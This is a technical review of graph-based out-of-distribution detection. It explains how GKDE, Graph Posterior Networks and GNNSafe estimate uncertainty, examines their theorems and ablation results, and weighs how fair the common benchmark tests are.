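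The bandwidth also affects how GKDE ranks the nodes. With σ = 1, a labelled node at distance 1 counts about 1,800 times as much as one at distance 4. With σ = 2, the ratio is only 6.5, so several distant labelled nodes can together outweigh a close one.

Proposition 1 of Zhao and colleagues states that if one node is at least as far as another from every labelled node, its vacuity is at least as high. This is because the kernel decreases with distance, so each labelled node contributes no more evidence to the first node than to the second. Many pairs of nodes fall outside the proposition. For example, if one node is at distances 1 and 5 from two labelled nodes and another is at distances 2 and 2, each is closer to one of the labelled nodes, so the proposition does not apply. The kernel gives these nodes total evidence of 0.242 and 0.108, respectively.

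### The trained model

The calculation so far has no learned weights and uses no node features. Stadler and colleagues test it alone as a detector under the name GKDE, and list the trained network separately as GKDE-GCN. Other papers often use "GKDE" for the trained network, which Zhao and colleagues call S-BGCN-T-K, for a subjective Bayesian GCN with a teacher and the kernel estimate.

The subjective GCN replaces the final softmax with a ReLU, so its outputs are non-negative but need not add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues describe these outputs as the Dirichlet parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls the new layer an evidence function, which seems the better reading, because ReLU can return zero and Dirichlet parameters must be positive.

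The Bayesian part is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Zhao and colleagues keep dropout on after training and run the network 100 times per prediction. They use the disagreement between the runs to calculate mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

For labelled nodes, the classification loss is

L = Σᵢ Σ_k [ (y_ik − E[p_ik])² + Var(p_ik) ]

where y_ik is 1 if k is the correct class of node i and 0 otherwise, and the mean and variance come from the predicted Dirichlet distribution. Parameters of (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) have the same mean, but if the first class is correct their losses are 0.50 and 0.39. The variance term therefore rewards a larger S on labelled nodes. Nothing in this loss directly limits S on unlabelled nodes, so the shared weights can also give a large S to papers on a new subject.

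GKDE supplies a target for those nodes. The full loss is

L + λ₁ KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α̂)] + λ₂ KL[P(y) ‖ P_teacher(y)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The λ₁ term pulls the predicted Dirichlet distribution towards the GKDE estimate. The λ₂ term pulls the class probabilities towards those of the teacher, an ordinary GCN trained beforehand. The weight λ₂ rises from 0 to 1 over the first 200 rounds of training.

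For a node far from all labels, the GKDE target is almost (1, 1, 1). If the network predicts (10, 1, 1) there, the divergence is 2.29. Zhao and colleagues used λ₁ = 0.1 for OOD detection, which adds 0.23 to the loss, and λ₁ = 0.001 for finding misclassified nodes, which adds 0.002. The larger λ₁ can lower classification accuracy, because the target has nearly equal class probabilities even for nodes close to a label. Stadler and colleagues found significantly higher accuracy at 0.001 than at 0.1. They used one setting for both tasks, arguing that choosing λ₁ separately for each leaks information about the task to the model.

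### The original experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on three citation networks, two networks of Amazon products that customers buy together, and a network of physicists who write papers together. They withheld one to five classes per network and trained on 20 labelled nodes from each remaining class. They scored 1,000 random test nodes, of which 38% to 55% were OOD.

The table gives AUROC in per cent. Every column except the last shows an uncertainty measure from the same model, S-BGCN-T-K. "Aleatoric" is the average entropy of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution.

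| Dataset | Vacuity | Aleatoric | Entropy | Dissonance | Mutual information | Ordinary GCN, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.6 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 75.5 | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Citeseer | 84.8 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 70.8 |
| PubMed | 74.6 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 67.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Amazon Photo | 93.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 76.4 | 32.2 | 84.4 |
| Amazon Computer | 82.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 76.6 | 55.4 | 74.0 |
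| Coauthor Physics | 91.3 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 61.8 | 89.1 |

Vacuity was the best measure on all six datasets, leading the next best by 6.4 points on Citeseer and by 1.4 to 2.4 points on the others. On four datasets (all but Citeseer and Coauthor Physics), scoring with entropy from the same trained model gave more than half of vacuity's advantage over the ordinary GCN, so most of that advantage did not depend on choosing vacuity as the score.

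Mutual information detected OOD nodes poorly, and on Amazon Photo it ranked most pairs of OOD and in-distribution nodes the wrong way round. Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first, that mutual information is always smaller than vacuity, cannot explain a low AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the nodes. The second is more convincing. In semi-supervised training the network processes the features of unlabelled nodes, including OOD ones, and its predictions for them may become stable even though they are wrong.

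They checked this idea on images, using 50 labelled handwritten digits and 49,950 unlabelled images, half of them pictures of clothing. When the model trained on the labelled digits alone, mutual information averaged 0.140 for digits and 0.249 for clothing. Three methods that also trained on the unlabelled images gave higher values for digits than for clothing, with one averaging 0.116 for digits and 0.049 for clothing.

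Zhao and colleagues added the components one at a time to see what each contributed. This table shows the AUROC of vacuity at each stage.

| Dataset | Subjective GCN | + dropout | + teacher | + GKDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.0 | 76.3 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 72.7 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| PubMed | 71.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 64.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 93.4 |
| Amazon Computer | 56.9 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 82.3 |
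| Coauthor Physics | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 91.3 |

On Amazon Photo, GKDE raised the AUROC from 64.0% to 93.4%, the largest gain in the experiment. The gain on Amazon Computer was 28.6 points, while those on the other four datasets ranged from 2.6 to 6.2 points. The two large gains partly reflect a weakness of the subjective GCN itself. Without GKDE, its vacuity scored about 20 points below the entropy of an ordinary GCN on both Amazon networks. GKDE also improved other measures on these networks, raising the AUROC of entropy on Amazon Photo from 79.8% to 91.4%.

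On Cora the teacher is associated with a gain of 8.2 points and GKDE with 3.1, but differences in training may account for much of the teacher's apparent gain. The EDL-GCN baseline is also a GCN with a ReLU output and a squared-error loss, so it should behave much like the plain subjective GCN. Yet it reached 84.5% on Cora, compared with 75.0% for the subjective GCN.

The experiments also include no score for the GKDE estimate without a network, so they don't show how much the trained model improves on the distances alone.

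### Are OOD nodes far from labelled nodes?

Proposition 1 connects distance with vacuity. Zhao and colleagues infer from it that OOD nodes should have high vacuity, but this inference also requires OOD nodes to lie farther from the labelled nodes than ID nodes do. Withholding classes makes this likely on a homophilic graph. Nodes of a withheld class have no labels, and their neighbours mostly belong to the same class, so the nearest labelled node tends to be several links away.

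A few links can break the pattern. Suppose 50 papers on a new subject cite one another, and one of them also cites a labelled paper. That paper is at distance 1 from the labelled paper, its neighbours in the group are at distance 2 or less, and their neighbours are at distance 3 or less. A single citation has brought the whole group closer to the training data. The shortest-path distance doesn't depend on how many routes connect two nodes, so this one citation gives the paper as much evidence from that label as it would get if the two papers also shared many references.

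ID nodes can also be far from labels. A paper on a familiar subject may be in a part of the graph with no labels. If that part is disconnected from the rest, the paper's distance to every label is infinite, so GKDE assigns it no evidence and a vacuity of 1. With 20 labels per class, which ID papers look unfamiliar can depend on which papers were chosen for labelling.

The GKDE estimate cannot detect shifts in features, because replacing a paper's words with noise leaves all distances unchanged. Stadler and colleagues therefore left methods that ignore features out of their tests with noisy features. The trained network, GKDE-GCN, does use features, but its GKDE target does not depend on them. When Stadler and colleagues gave nodes Gaussian noise as features on CoraML, a version of the Cora network, GKDE-GCN had an AUROC of 1.4%, which means it almost always assigned more evidence to the noisy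 nodes.

### The cost of the distances

GKDE needs the distance from every node to every labelled node. For Cora with 80 labels, that means about 217,000 distances, which take little computation. The ogbn-Arxiv citation network has 169,343 papers, and the number of labelled papers is of the same order. If half the papers had labels, GKDE would need about 14 billion distances. Stadler and colleagues therefore describe the computation as growing with the square of the number of nodes. Zhao and colleagues omit this step from their complexity table, which lists the same training complexity with and without GKDE.

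Stopping each search after three or four links would save work on a sparse graph, because labels farther away add almost nothing when σ is 1. Nodes with no label within the limit would then all have a vacuity of 1. The saving could be small on a dense graph such as Amazon Computer, where products have about 39 links each on average and a few steps may reach much of the network. Stadler and colleagues also tried a related method that avoids computing shortest paths by spreading the labels along the links in ten rounds of averaging.

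The network needs the distances only during training. Afterwards, it predicts the Dirichlet parameters from the features and links. Most of its computation at that stage goes to 100 runs with dropout. *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes* (2023), which proposes a rival detector called OODGAT, lists these repeated runs as a drawback of GKDE. Mutual information requires them, but a single run is enough to compute vacuity. In the component tests, adding dropout changed the AUROC of vacuity by at most 1.3 points, so a user who wants only vacuity could probably skip the extra runs.

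## How does a Graph Posterior Network estimate what it does not know?

Like GKDE, GPN gives each node a Dirichlet distribution and treats a node with little evidence as OOD. But it computes evidence from each node's own features before it uses the links. An MLP turns the features into a short vector, and a density estimate for each class turns that vector into pseudo-counts, which serve as the evidence. GPN then averages the pseudo-counts over the graph and adds the averages to a prior of 1 per class.

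### From features to pseudo-counts

For most datasets, Stadler and colleagues use an MLP with 64 hidden units that outputs a latent vector z of 16 numbers. For a paper in CoraML, the input is 2,879 word indicators. Because the MLP uses no links, z does not depend on where the paper is in the graph. Most rival detectors use a GCN as encoder, which complicates comparisons with GPN.

The next step estimates how densely the training nodes of each class cover the region around z. GPN does this with a normalizing flow, a way of building a complicated density out of a simple one. The flow starts with a standard Gaussian and moves its points with an invertible function q. The density falls where q spreads the points out and rises where q crowds them together:

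p(z) = p₀(q⁻¹(z)) × |det ∂q⁻¹/∂z|

Here p₀ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much q⁻¹ stretches or shrinks volume near z. In one dimension, q(u) = 2u + 3 moves the centre from 0 to 3 and doubles all distances, so the density at the centre falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

GPN chains ten radial flows for each class. A radial flow moves points towards or away from a reference point u₀:

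q(u) = u + b(u − u₀) / (a + ‖u − u₀‖)

The reference point u₀ and the numbers a and b are learned, with a > 0 and b > −a to keep q invertible. A positive b pushes points away from u₀, which lowers the density there, and a negative b pulls them toward it.

The pseudo-count for class c is then

β_c = N × p(z | c)

where N is a constant called the certainty budget. A density must add up to 1 over the whole latent space, so raising it in one region lowers it elsewhere. GPN therefore can't give high evidence everywhere. The subjective GCN has no such constraint and relies on the GKDE target instead.

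Stadler and colleagues set N to (4π)^(H/2), where H is the length of z. For H = 16, N is about 620 million, but densities in 16 dimensions are tiny. A standard Gaussian peaks at about 0.0000004, and multiplying that by N gives a pseudo-count of 256. The scale of the counts is therefore a design choice, so a count of 256 doesn't mean that 256 similar papers exist.

### Spreading the counts over the graph

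GPN spreads the counts with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at node v. At each step the walker returns to v with probability τ, called the teleport probability, and otherwise follows a random link. The weight Π_vu is the share of time that the walker spends at node u in the long run. The spread counts and final Dirichlet parameters are

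β_c^agg(v) = Σ_u Π_vu β_c(u)

α_c(v) = 1 + β_c^agg(v)

Adding counts to a prior in this way is a Bayesian update. With a uniform prior, observing β_c labels of each class c would produce this Dirichlet posterior, but GPN estimates these counts instead of observing them.

Suppose a paper has no feature evidence, so its own counts are (0, 0). Two neighbours have counts of (20, 2) and (10, 1), with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the paper's own weight is 0.2. It receives

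0.2 × (0, 0) + 0.5 × (20, 2) + 0.3 × (10, 1) = (13, 1.3)

Without the network, the paper's Dirichlet parameters are (1, 1) and its vacuity is 1. With the network, they are (14, 2.3), its vacuity is 0.12, and the first class has a probability of 0.86. The paper's text looks unfamiliar, but its citations provide strong evidence for the first class. The low vacuity is appropriate if the paper has a garbled abstract but belongs to a familiar subject, though not if it is the first paper on a new subject.

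In practice, GPN approximates the weights with ten rounds of

B ← (1 − τ) Â B + τ B⁰

where B⁰ holds the original counts. GNNSafe's averaging eventually gives every node in a connected graph the same score, but here each round adds back some of the original counts. With τ = 0.1, the value used on CoraML, a node's own counts always keep at least a tenth of the weight. The averaging is still broad: the term for ten-link walks has a coefficient of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, although such walks often double back.

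Stadler and colleagues describe the weights of a random walk as probabilities, which add up to 1. Their experiments, however, used the GCN matrix Â, whose rows need not add up to 1. If a paper has three neighbours, each with no other links, its row adds up to 1.31 and each neighbour's row adds up to 0.85. The final evidence therefore depends partly on how many links a node and its neighbours have.

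*Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) compares the two versions. The one with true random-walk weights fits the probabilistic description better, but it was worse at detecting withheld classes on all six datasets, by 2.5 to 8.8 points of AUROC when scored by total counts.

### The training loss

GPN trains the encoder and the flows together, after five warm-up rounds that fit only the flows. For a labelled node of class y, the loss is

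L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) − λ H[Dir(α)]

S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Together, the first two terms are the expected value of −log p_y under the Dirichlet distribution, known as the uncertain cross-entropy (UCE). For the paper with parameters (14, 2.3), the UCE is 0.16 if the first class is correct and 2.16 if the second is.

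The last term rewards a high entropy H, meaning a spread-out Dirichlet distribution. Without it, more evidence would always lower the loss when the prediction is good. For example, parameters of (9, 1) and (90, 10) have the same mean, but the UCE falls from 0.111 to 0.106. Damke and Hüllermeier point out that the UCE is minimized by a distribution concentrated on a single probability vector, which has no epistemic uncertainty.

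The weight λ then largely determines how much evidence a familiar node gets. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* shows that, for a model flexible enough to fit anything, the ideal solution of this loss has parameters 1 + p_c/λ, where p_c is the true probability of class c, so the total evidence is 1/λ for every node. With λ = 0.001, the setting for most of GPN's datasets, that is 1,000 pseudo-observations, regardless of the training graph's size.

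Experiments on artificial graphs support this. GPN's epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, stayed roughly constant as the graphs grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, although more data should have reduced it. This is a reason to doubt that GPN's evidence represents knowledge gained from data. The problem matters less for OOD detection, which only requires unfamiliar nodes to get less evidence than familiar ones.

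### Three axioms and the theorems behind them

Stadler and colleagues built GPN around three axioms about how uncertainty should behave on a homophilic graph, and proved a theorem for each.

The first axiom concerns a node without network effects. Its prediction should depend only on its own features, and features further from the training data should make it more uncertain. The theorem covers an extreme case, in which a node's features are multiplied by an ever larger number δ. Within each of its linear regions, a ReLU encoder has the form f(x) = Vx + a. If the rows of every such matrix V are linearly independent, then for almost every x and every class c,

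p(f(δx) | c) → 0 as δ → ∞

The pseudo-counts go to zero and the Dirichlet parameters return to (1, …, 1). Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary classifier's softmax confidence tends to 1 in the same situation.

Under the second axiom, a node that is confident on its own should make its neighbours more confident. The theorem is that a node's total evidence after spreading rises whenever a neighbour's feature evidence rises, which follows from the weighted sum. In the example above, doubling the first neighbour's counts to (40, 4) raises the paper's total evidence from 14.3 to 25.3.

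The third axiom is that aleatoric uncertainty should be higher when a node's neighbours are ambiguous or contradict one another. The first half of the theorem is that the entropy of a node's prediction after spreading is at least a weighted average of the entropies of the individual predictions, with more weight on nodes that have more evidence. The second half is that the entropy increases if any node's probability for the winning class falls. The proof requires that class to remain the winner, but the theorem omits this condition. Once another class becomes the winner, further change can bring the predictions into agreement and lower the entropy.

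If two neighbours with equal weights have counts of (20, 2) and (2, 20), their average is (11, 11). Each neighbour's prediction has an entropy of 0.30, while the combined prediction has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two classes. The total evidence stays at 22, so GPN treats the conflict as entirely aleatoric.

Damke and Hüllermeier dispute this treatment. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but more data can settle a conflict between two neighbours if the node keeps gaining links. In a standard model of growing networks, a node's expected number of links grows with the square root of the network's size, so it has ten times as many links when the network is a hundred times larger. They argue that citation networks behave like this, and that a conflict should therefore raise epistemic uncertainty.

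Their variant, LOP-GPN, averages the neighbours' Dirichlet densities instead of their counts. For (20, 2) and (2, 20), the average keeps two separate peaks. The entropy of the mean is 0.69 under both methods, but GPN splits it into 0.67 aleatoric and 0.02 epistemic, while LOP-GPN splits it into 0.36 and 0.34. In *CUQ-GNN* (2024), the same two researchers show that GPN's rule amounts to multiplying the densities, each raised to the power of its weight. One advantage of GPN's rule is that updating the pooled opinion on new data gives the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling them.

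The choice made little difference to the detection of withheld classes. When both models used random-walk weights and total counts as the score, LOP-GPN did better than GPN on four datasets and worse on two, always by less than three points. GPN with its original weights did better than both on all six datasets.

The second and third axioms assume homophily, and Stadler and colleagues state that GPN does not address heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes might reasonably differ in uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025), Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues report that such methods perform worse on heterophilic graphs. They propose estimating one density from the representations at all layers of a GNN, because each layer adds different information about the class on a heterophilic graph.

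### A gap in the first theorem

In *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization*, Hart, Lou and colleagues (2023) found an oversight in the theorem behind the first axiom. The theorem assumes that V has independent rows in every region, but they show with examples that a two-layer ReLU network can't satisfy this. The simplest example is f(x) = ReLU(x), which maps every negative number to zero. V is zero in that region, so the output stays at zero even when a negative input is multiplied by 1,000.

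The same happens in higher dimensions. For a network C·ReLU(Bx) with an invertible matrix B, every entry of Bx is negative on a cone of inputs, and the network maps all of these inputs to the zero vector. The density at the zero vector is the same however far out the input lies, and it may be high if training nodes map close to it.

The theorem therefore does not hold universally, but the failing case is probably rare. Unless all the hidden units switch off, or their contributions cancel exactly, the latent vector grows without limit and the density still goes to zero. For 64 hidden units with random weights, the chance that a given direction switches off all of them is 1 in 2⁶⁴. Training could make such directions more common, so this calculation does not prove that a trained network is safe. The experimental results are reassuring, however. On CoraML, GPN's feature evidence detected nodes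 with Gaussian noise as features with an AUROC of 100%.

### One score with the network and one without

GPN computes two epistemic scores for each node. The score without network effects uses the evidence from the node's own features, before the spreading step, and is meant to detect unusual features. The score with network effects uses the evidence after spreading and is meant to detect nodes in an unfamiliar part of the graph.

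The table gives the AUROC of each score in per cent, as measured by Stadler and colleagues, with the network first.

| OOD nodes | CoraML | Amazon Photo | ogbn-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | 86.3 / 81.0 | 92.0 / 76.6 | 74.8 / 62.2 |
| Random zeros and ones as features | 55.2 / 89.5 | 60.5 / 75.2 | 55.8 / 93.1 |
| Gaussian noise as features | 56.5 / 100 | 61.9 / 100 | 55.9 / 95.5 |

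Averaging helps detect withheld classes, whose nodes tend to link to one another, but it almost completely hides a single noisy node among ordinary neighbours. GPN users must therefore decide in advance which kind of anomaly matters, or monitor both scores. The random zeros and ones also differ greatly from real features, since a CoraML paper contains about 50 of the 2,879 words and a random one would contain about 1,440.

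GPN hides the noise partly by design, because this lets it classify a damaged node from its neighbours. On CoraML, GPN correctly classified 81.5% of the nodes with Gaussian noise. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 5% even when 80% of all nodes had noisy features. Damke and Hüllermeier reported only 17.9% accuracy for GPN in their own Gaussian-noise test on CoraML, although they built on the same code and used the same settings. The reason for the difference is unclear.

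Stadler and colleagues also examined the CoraML papers with the highest uncertainty scores. Without the network, these papers had short or unconventional abstracts, one of which began "Internal Report 97-01". With the network, 78 of the 100 highest-scoring papers lay outside the largest connected part of the graph. A high score with the network can mean that a paper is poorly connected, whatever its subject.

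### Where the averaging happens

To find out how much the spreading step contributes, Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with versions that use the links at other stages. PostNet, the earlier model that GPN extends, treats every node as independent. These results are percentages for validation nodes on CoraML.

| Model | Use of the links | Accuracy | AUROC, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | None | 52.2 | 70.1 |
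| PostNet-Diff | Spreads counts after training only | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| GPN | Spreads counts in training and prediction | 81.6 | 87.3 |
| GPN-LOG | Spreads the logarithms of the counts | 82.9 | 70.9 |

Spreading the counts of a trained PostNet improved detection by 8.3 points, and including the spreading in training added another 8.9. When training includes spreading, the loss at a labelled node depends on the counts of the nodes around it, so unlabelled nodes also influence the encoder and the flows.

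Averaging logarithms gave the best accuracy but lowered AUROC by 16.4 points. A likely cause is that the average of logarithms corresponds to a geometric mean, which a single tiny value can pull down. For example, counts of 100 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 50 but a geometric mean of 1. One odd neighbour could therefore make a familiar paper appear to have little evidence behind it.

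The same experiment included APPNP, a classifier that spreads class predictions with Personalized PageRank and estimates no densities. When its aleatoric uncertainty was used for detection, it scored 84.8% on withheld classes, only 2.6 points below GPN. With Gaussian noise as features, it scored 16.3%, against 100% for GPN. On CoraML, the density estimate was essential for detecting extreme features but added little for detecting withheld classes.

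*CUQ-GNN* passes messages before estimating densities. It replaces GPN's MLP with a GNN, estimates densities from the GNN's output and omits the spreading step. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty* tested three versions of CUQ-GNN on PubMed, using mutual information as the score. On withheld classes they reached 59.1% to 64.3%, well below GPN's 76.9%. On Gaussian noise they reached 68.4% to 99.4%, above the 64.2% that GPN reached when scored with the network. Which order works better therefore depends on the kind of shift.

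The other settings mattered less. Changing the teleport probability from 0.05 to 0.2 moved the AUROC for withheld classes on CoraML by less than one point, and a latent vector of 6 numbers did slightly better than one of 16.

### Features that the encoder discards

Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that GPN's first theorem does not cover OOD nodes that resemble ID nodes. They add that the right behaviour for such nodes is debatable, because some users want a model to tolerate small shifts and others want it to flag them. They also warn that GPN is unlikely to detect changes in features that are irrelevant to the classification task, because the encoder may not preserve those features.

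Hart and colleagues regard this last problem as the main weakness of the UCE loss. Suppose the known subjects are support vector machines and neural networks, and the new subject is reinforcement learning. Terms such as "actor critic" would identify the new papers, but they don't help separate the two known subjects. The loss covers only labelled nodes, so it doesn't train the encoder to keep those terms.

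Hart and colleagues prove that if the classes don't overlap and the networks are flexible enough, the UCE loss can come arbitrarily close to zero. The encoder only has to map each class into a tiny ball in the latent space, with all of that class's density inside. The loss does not control where papers on other subjects land, so some may land inside a ball. The links can't correct this if the new papers land in the ball of one known class and cite only that class and one another, because every count in the average is then high. GPN can then give the new papers unlimited evidence while classifying all the known papers perfectly. The proofs leave out the entropy term, and Hart and colleagues only conjecture that adding it would not solve the problem.

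Their remedy is an extra loss that keeps linked nodes similar. It comes in two forms, and they choose between them for each dataset:

R_D = Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖²

R_α = Σ [ KL(α_i ‖ α_j) + KL(α_j ‖ α_i) ]

Both sums run over all links. R_D compares the latent vectors of two linked nodes, and R_α compares their Dirichlet distributions before spreading. Because unlabelled nodes also have links, papers on a new subject now affect training. The loss favours placing them close together in the latent space, but it doesn't directly push them away from the known classes. If the weight is too large, the encoder degenerates, since R_D is lowest when all nodes share one latent vector.

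The extra loss term addresses the problem of lost features, but it does not fix the theorem, because a ReLU encoder still has regions where its output is constant.

Hart and colleagues also retuned λ and tried activation functions other than ReLU. Their component tests measure the effects of these changes separately. The table gives the AUROC (%) for withheld classes, using the score with the network.

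| Dataset | GPN | + new λ | + new activation | + distance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 86.3 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Citeseer | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| PubMed | 73.9 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 81.8 |

The full method gained 8.2 points on Citeseer and 7.9 on PubMed, but the distance loss accounts for only 1.0 and 3.4 of those points. On CoraML, the distance loss added 0.2. The rest of the gains came from tuning that could also have been applied to plain GPN. Among the five other datasets, the full method improved results by 1.6 points on Amazon Computer and 0.3 on Amazon Photo, and was slightly worse on the other three. On Citeseer and Amazon Photo, the best weight for the distance loss was below one billionth, so the loss may have had very little effect there.

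PubMed is the clearest success, and *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty* retested both forms on it. R_α raised the AUROC for withheld classes from 76.9% to 85.7%, while R_D gave 76.4%. Neither changed the detection of noisy features by more than about two points. The benefit on PubMed thus came from making the evidence for linked papers more similar, and Hart and colleagues expect a smaller benefit on heterophilic graphs.

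## Which test data make a comparison fair?

A detector's score depends heavily on the test, because researchers usually have to construct the OOD nodes themselves. They choose what to change about a node, how much to change it, and whether OOD nodes have ID neighbours. These are the tests that recur in comparisons of GNNSafe, GPN and GKDE:

| Test | OOD nodes | Links between ID and OOD nodes |
|---|---|---|
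| Label leave-out | Nodes from classes without training labels | Yes |
| Feature noise | Single nodes with random features | Yes, all neighbours are unchanged |
| Structure manipulation | A second graph with random links | None |
| Feature interpolation | A second graph with mixed features | None, as far as the published numbers show |
| Twitch regions | Players from other regions | None |
| ogbn-Arxiv years | Papers from after 2017 | Common in the full network |

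### Withheld classes

In label leave-out, researchers pick some classes, remove their labels from the training data and count their nodes as OOD. The detector must identify nodes that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. In a citation network, a paper's words and citations can both reveal this.

Label leave-out suits all three methods when the graph is homophilic, because papers on a withheld subject then tend to cite one another and to lie far from any labelled paper. It therefore favours graph-based detectors over those that treat nodes independently, but it doesn't obviously favour one of the three over the others.

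The difficulty of the test depends on which classes are withheld. Withholding a subject that shares much of its vocabulary with another gives a harder test than withholding one with its own vocabulary. A result for one choice of classes may therefore not hold for another.

### How unlabelled OOD nodes influence training

In a transductive test, the withheld papers stay in the graph during training and can influence the model in more than one way. For example, the GCN's averaging mixes their words into the features of labelled papers.

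Some training losses use the unlabelled nodes directly, most clearly GKDE-GCN's. Its GKDE target is low for the many withheld papers that are far from labelled nodes, so the network is trained to give low evidence to the same papers it is later tested on. These papers are not identified as OOD during training, but the low targets still provide useful information that GNNSafe's classification loss does not. Unlabelled nodes have a weaker influence on GPN's training, through the effect of their pseudo-counts on the loss at nearby labelled nodes.

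Withheld papers may also affect the other papers' representations through batch normalization. The GCN that Wu and colleagues use as an encoder rescales each hidden unit by its mean and variance over all the nodes it processes together. If those nodes include the withheld papers, including them changes the scale of every other paper's representation.

This influence can also make detection harder, because a network may become stable on nodes it has processed many times. Zhao and colleagues saw this with unlabelled images of clothing, which had lower mutual information than familiar digits.

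An inductive version of the test would delete the withheld papers and their links before training and restore them afterwards. This would be closer to what happens when papers on a new subject appear. Running both versions would show how much each method relies on processing the test nodes during training.

### Noise in one node at a time

Stadler and colleagues designed their feature-noise test to isolate the effect of a node's own features. They chose a random subset of nodes and replaced the features of one node at a time, leaving all others unchanged. The new features were either zeros and ones with equal probability (Bernoulli noise) or draws from a standard Gaussian. They then compared the model's uncertainty about the node before and after the change.

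A detector must detect a node with unusual features in an ordinary neighbourhood. GPN's score without network effects suits this task, which is the worst case for methods that average over neighbours.

The noise is also very different from the text of a paper on a new subject. Stadler and colleagues call the Bernoulli noise a small perturbation because the features remain zeros and ones, but it gives a CoraML paper nearly 30 times as many words as usual. Counting the words would detect almost every changed node. Gaussian noise is even easier to detect, since a check for negative numbers would find it. The test is a good model of corrupted data, but it gives little evidence of how well a method detects papers with plausible text on an unfamiliar subject.

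### A second graph made of OOD nodes

Wu and colleagues use two other synthetic tests on Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS, a network of computer scientists who write papers together. In both tests, the original graph is the in-distribution data.

Structure manipulation generates a random graph from a stochastic block model, which divides the nodes into blocks and links each pair with a probability that depends only on their blocks. Feature interpolation creates each OOD node's features by randomly mixing existing ones.

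The description of structure manipulation mentions a newly generated graph, while the description of feature interpolation only implies one. The published scores suggest that both tests use a complete second graph. A detector that gives every node the same score has an AUPR equal to the share of nodes in the target group, here the ID group. On Cora, ODIN, a detector from image recognition, had an AUROC of about 50% and an AUPR of 27.0% in both tests. The standard Cora split has 1,000 test papers. Adding a full second copy of the graph, with 2,708 nodes, would make the ID share 1,000/3,708, or 27.0%.

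If the ID and OOD graphs are separate, averaging never mixes ID scores with OOD scores and can only make the scores within each graph more alike. Suppose the ID and OOD energies are normally distributed with means of −4 and −3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 76%. If averaging halves both standard deviations and leaves the means unchanged, the AUROC rises to 92% because the two distributions overlap less, although averaging has added no information about which graph is unfamiliar. If the OOD graph had the lower mean instead, the same averaging would reduce the AUROC from 24% to 8%.

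These tests may overstate the benefit of averaging in a mixed graph. This is a plausible inference, and the results on Cora are consistent with it. Averaging raised the AUROC of the energy score by 15.8 points for structure manipulation and 7.3 for feature interpolation, but only 1.4 for withheld classes. But the last test had less room for improvement, since the energy score already reached 91.4% before averaging.

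Structure manipulation also favours energy scores because random links tend to raise a node's energy. If a node's three neighbours are all on the same subject, they might each have logits of (4, 0, 0), which average to (4, 0, 0) and give an energy of −4.04. Three random neighbours might instead have logits of (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), which average to (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) and give an energy of −2.43.

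GPN's total evidence does not depend on whether a node's neighbours agree. If each neighbour has 20 pseudo-counts for its own subject, the average total is 20 even when the subjects differ. In a separate test, Stadler and colleagues randomly changed a growing share of a graph's links and found that GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. They consider this reasonable because the average evidence in a neighbourhood does not change. For structure manipulation, Wu and colleagues reported AUROCs for GPN of 97.2% on Amazon Photo, 77.5% on Cora and 34.7% on Coauthor CS. The results may vary this much because GPN's averaging weights depend on the number of links, which may differ between the original and random graphs.

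Without a neural network, the GKDE estimate would detect nodes from any separate graph almost perfectly. No path connects the second graph to a labelled node, so every node in it has a vacuity of 1. An exact copy of Cora would get the same result, although it contains nothing unfamiliar. The trained GKDE-GCN cannot distinguish the graphs this way at test time, because it predicts evidence from features and links.

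Feature interpolation and single-node noise both test for changes in features, but they favour opposite designs. After interpolation, an unusual node has unusual neighbours, so averaging over neighbours strengthens the signal, whereas it hides the signal when only one node is noisy. Anyone claiming that a method "detects feature shifts" therefore needs to specify how many of the neighbours have shifted as well.

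### Regions and years

The Twitch and ogbn-Arxiv tests use real differences between groups of nodes. On Twitch, the German network is ID, and the Spanish, French and Russian networks are OOD. The features describe the games a user plays, and the label records whether the user streams mature content. Both labels exist in every region, so a detector meant only to find new classes should treat every user as ID. To separate the regions, a detector must respond to differences in games or link patterns. The regional networks are not connected to each other, so averaging cannot mix ID and OOD scores here either.

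An average over regions can hide large differences. GNNSafe had an AUROC of 87.9% for the Russian network but 49.1% for the Spanish one. Some of the overall Twitch scores that Wu and colleagues report are not averages. GKDE's overall AUROC of 46.5% is its Russian result, while its mean over the three regions is 48.1%. ODIN's overall AUROC is 58.2%, but its regional mean is 67.4%, slightly above GNNSafe's 66.8%.

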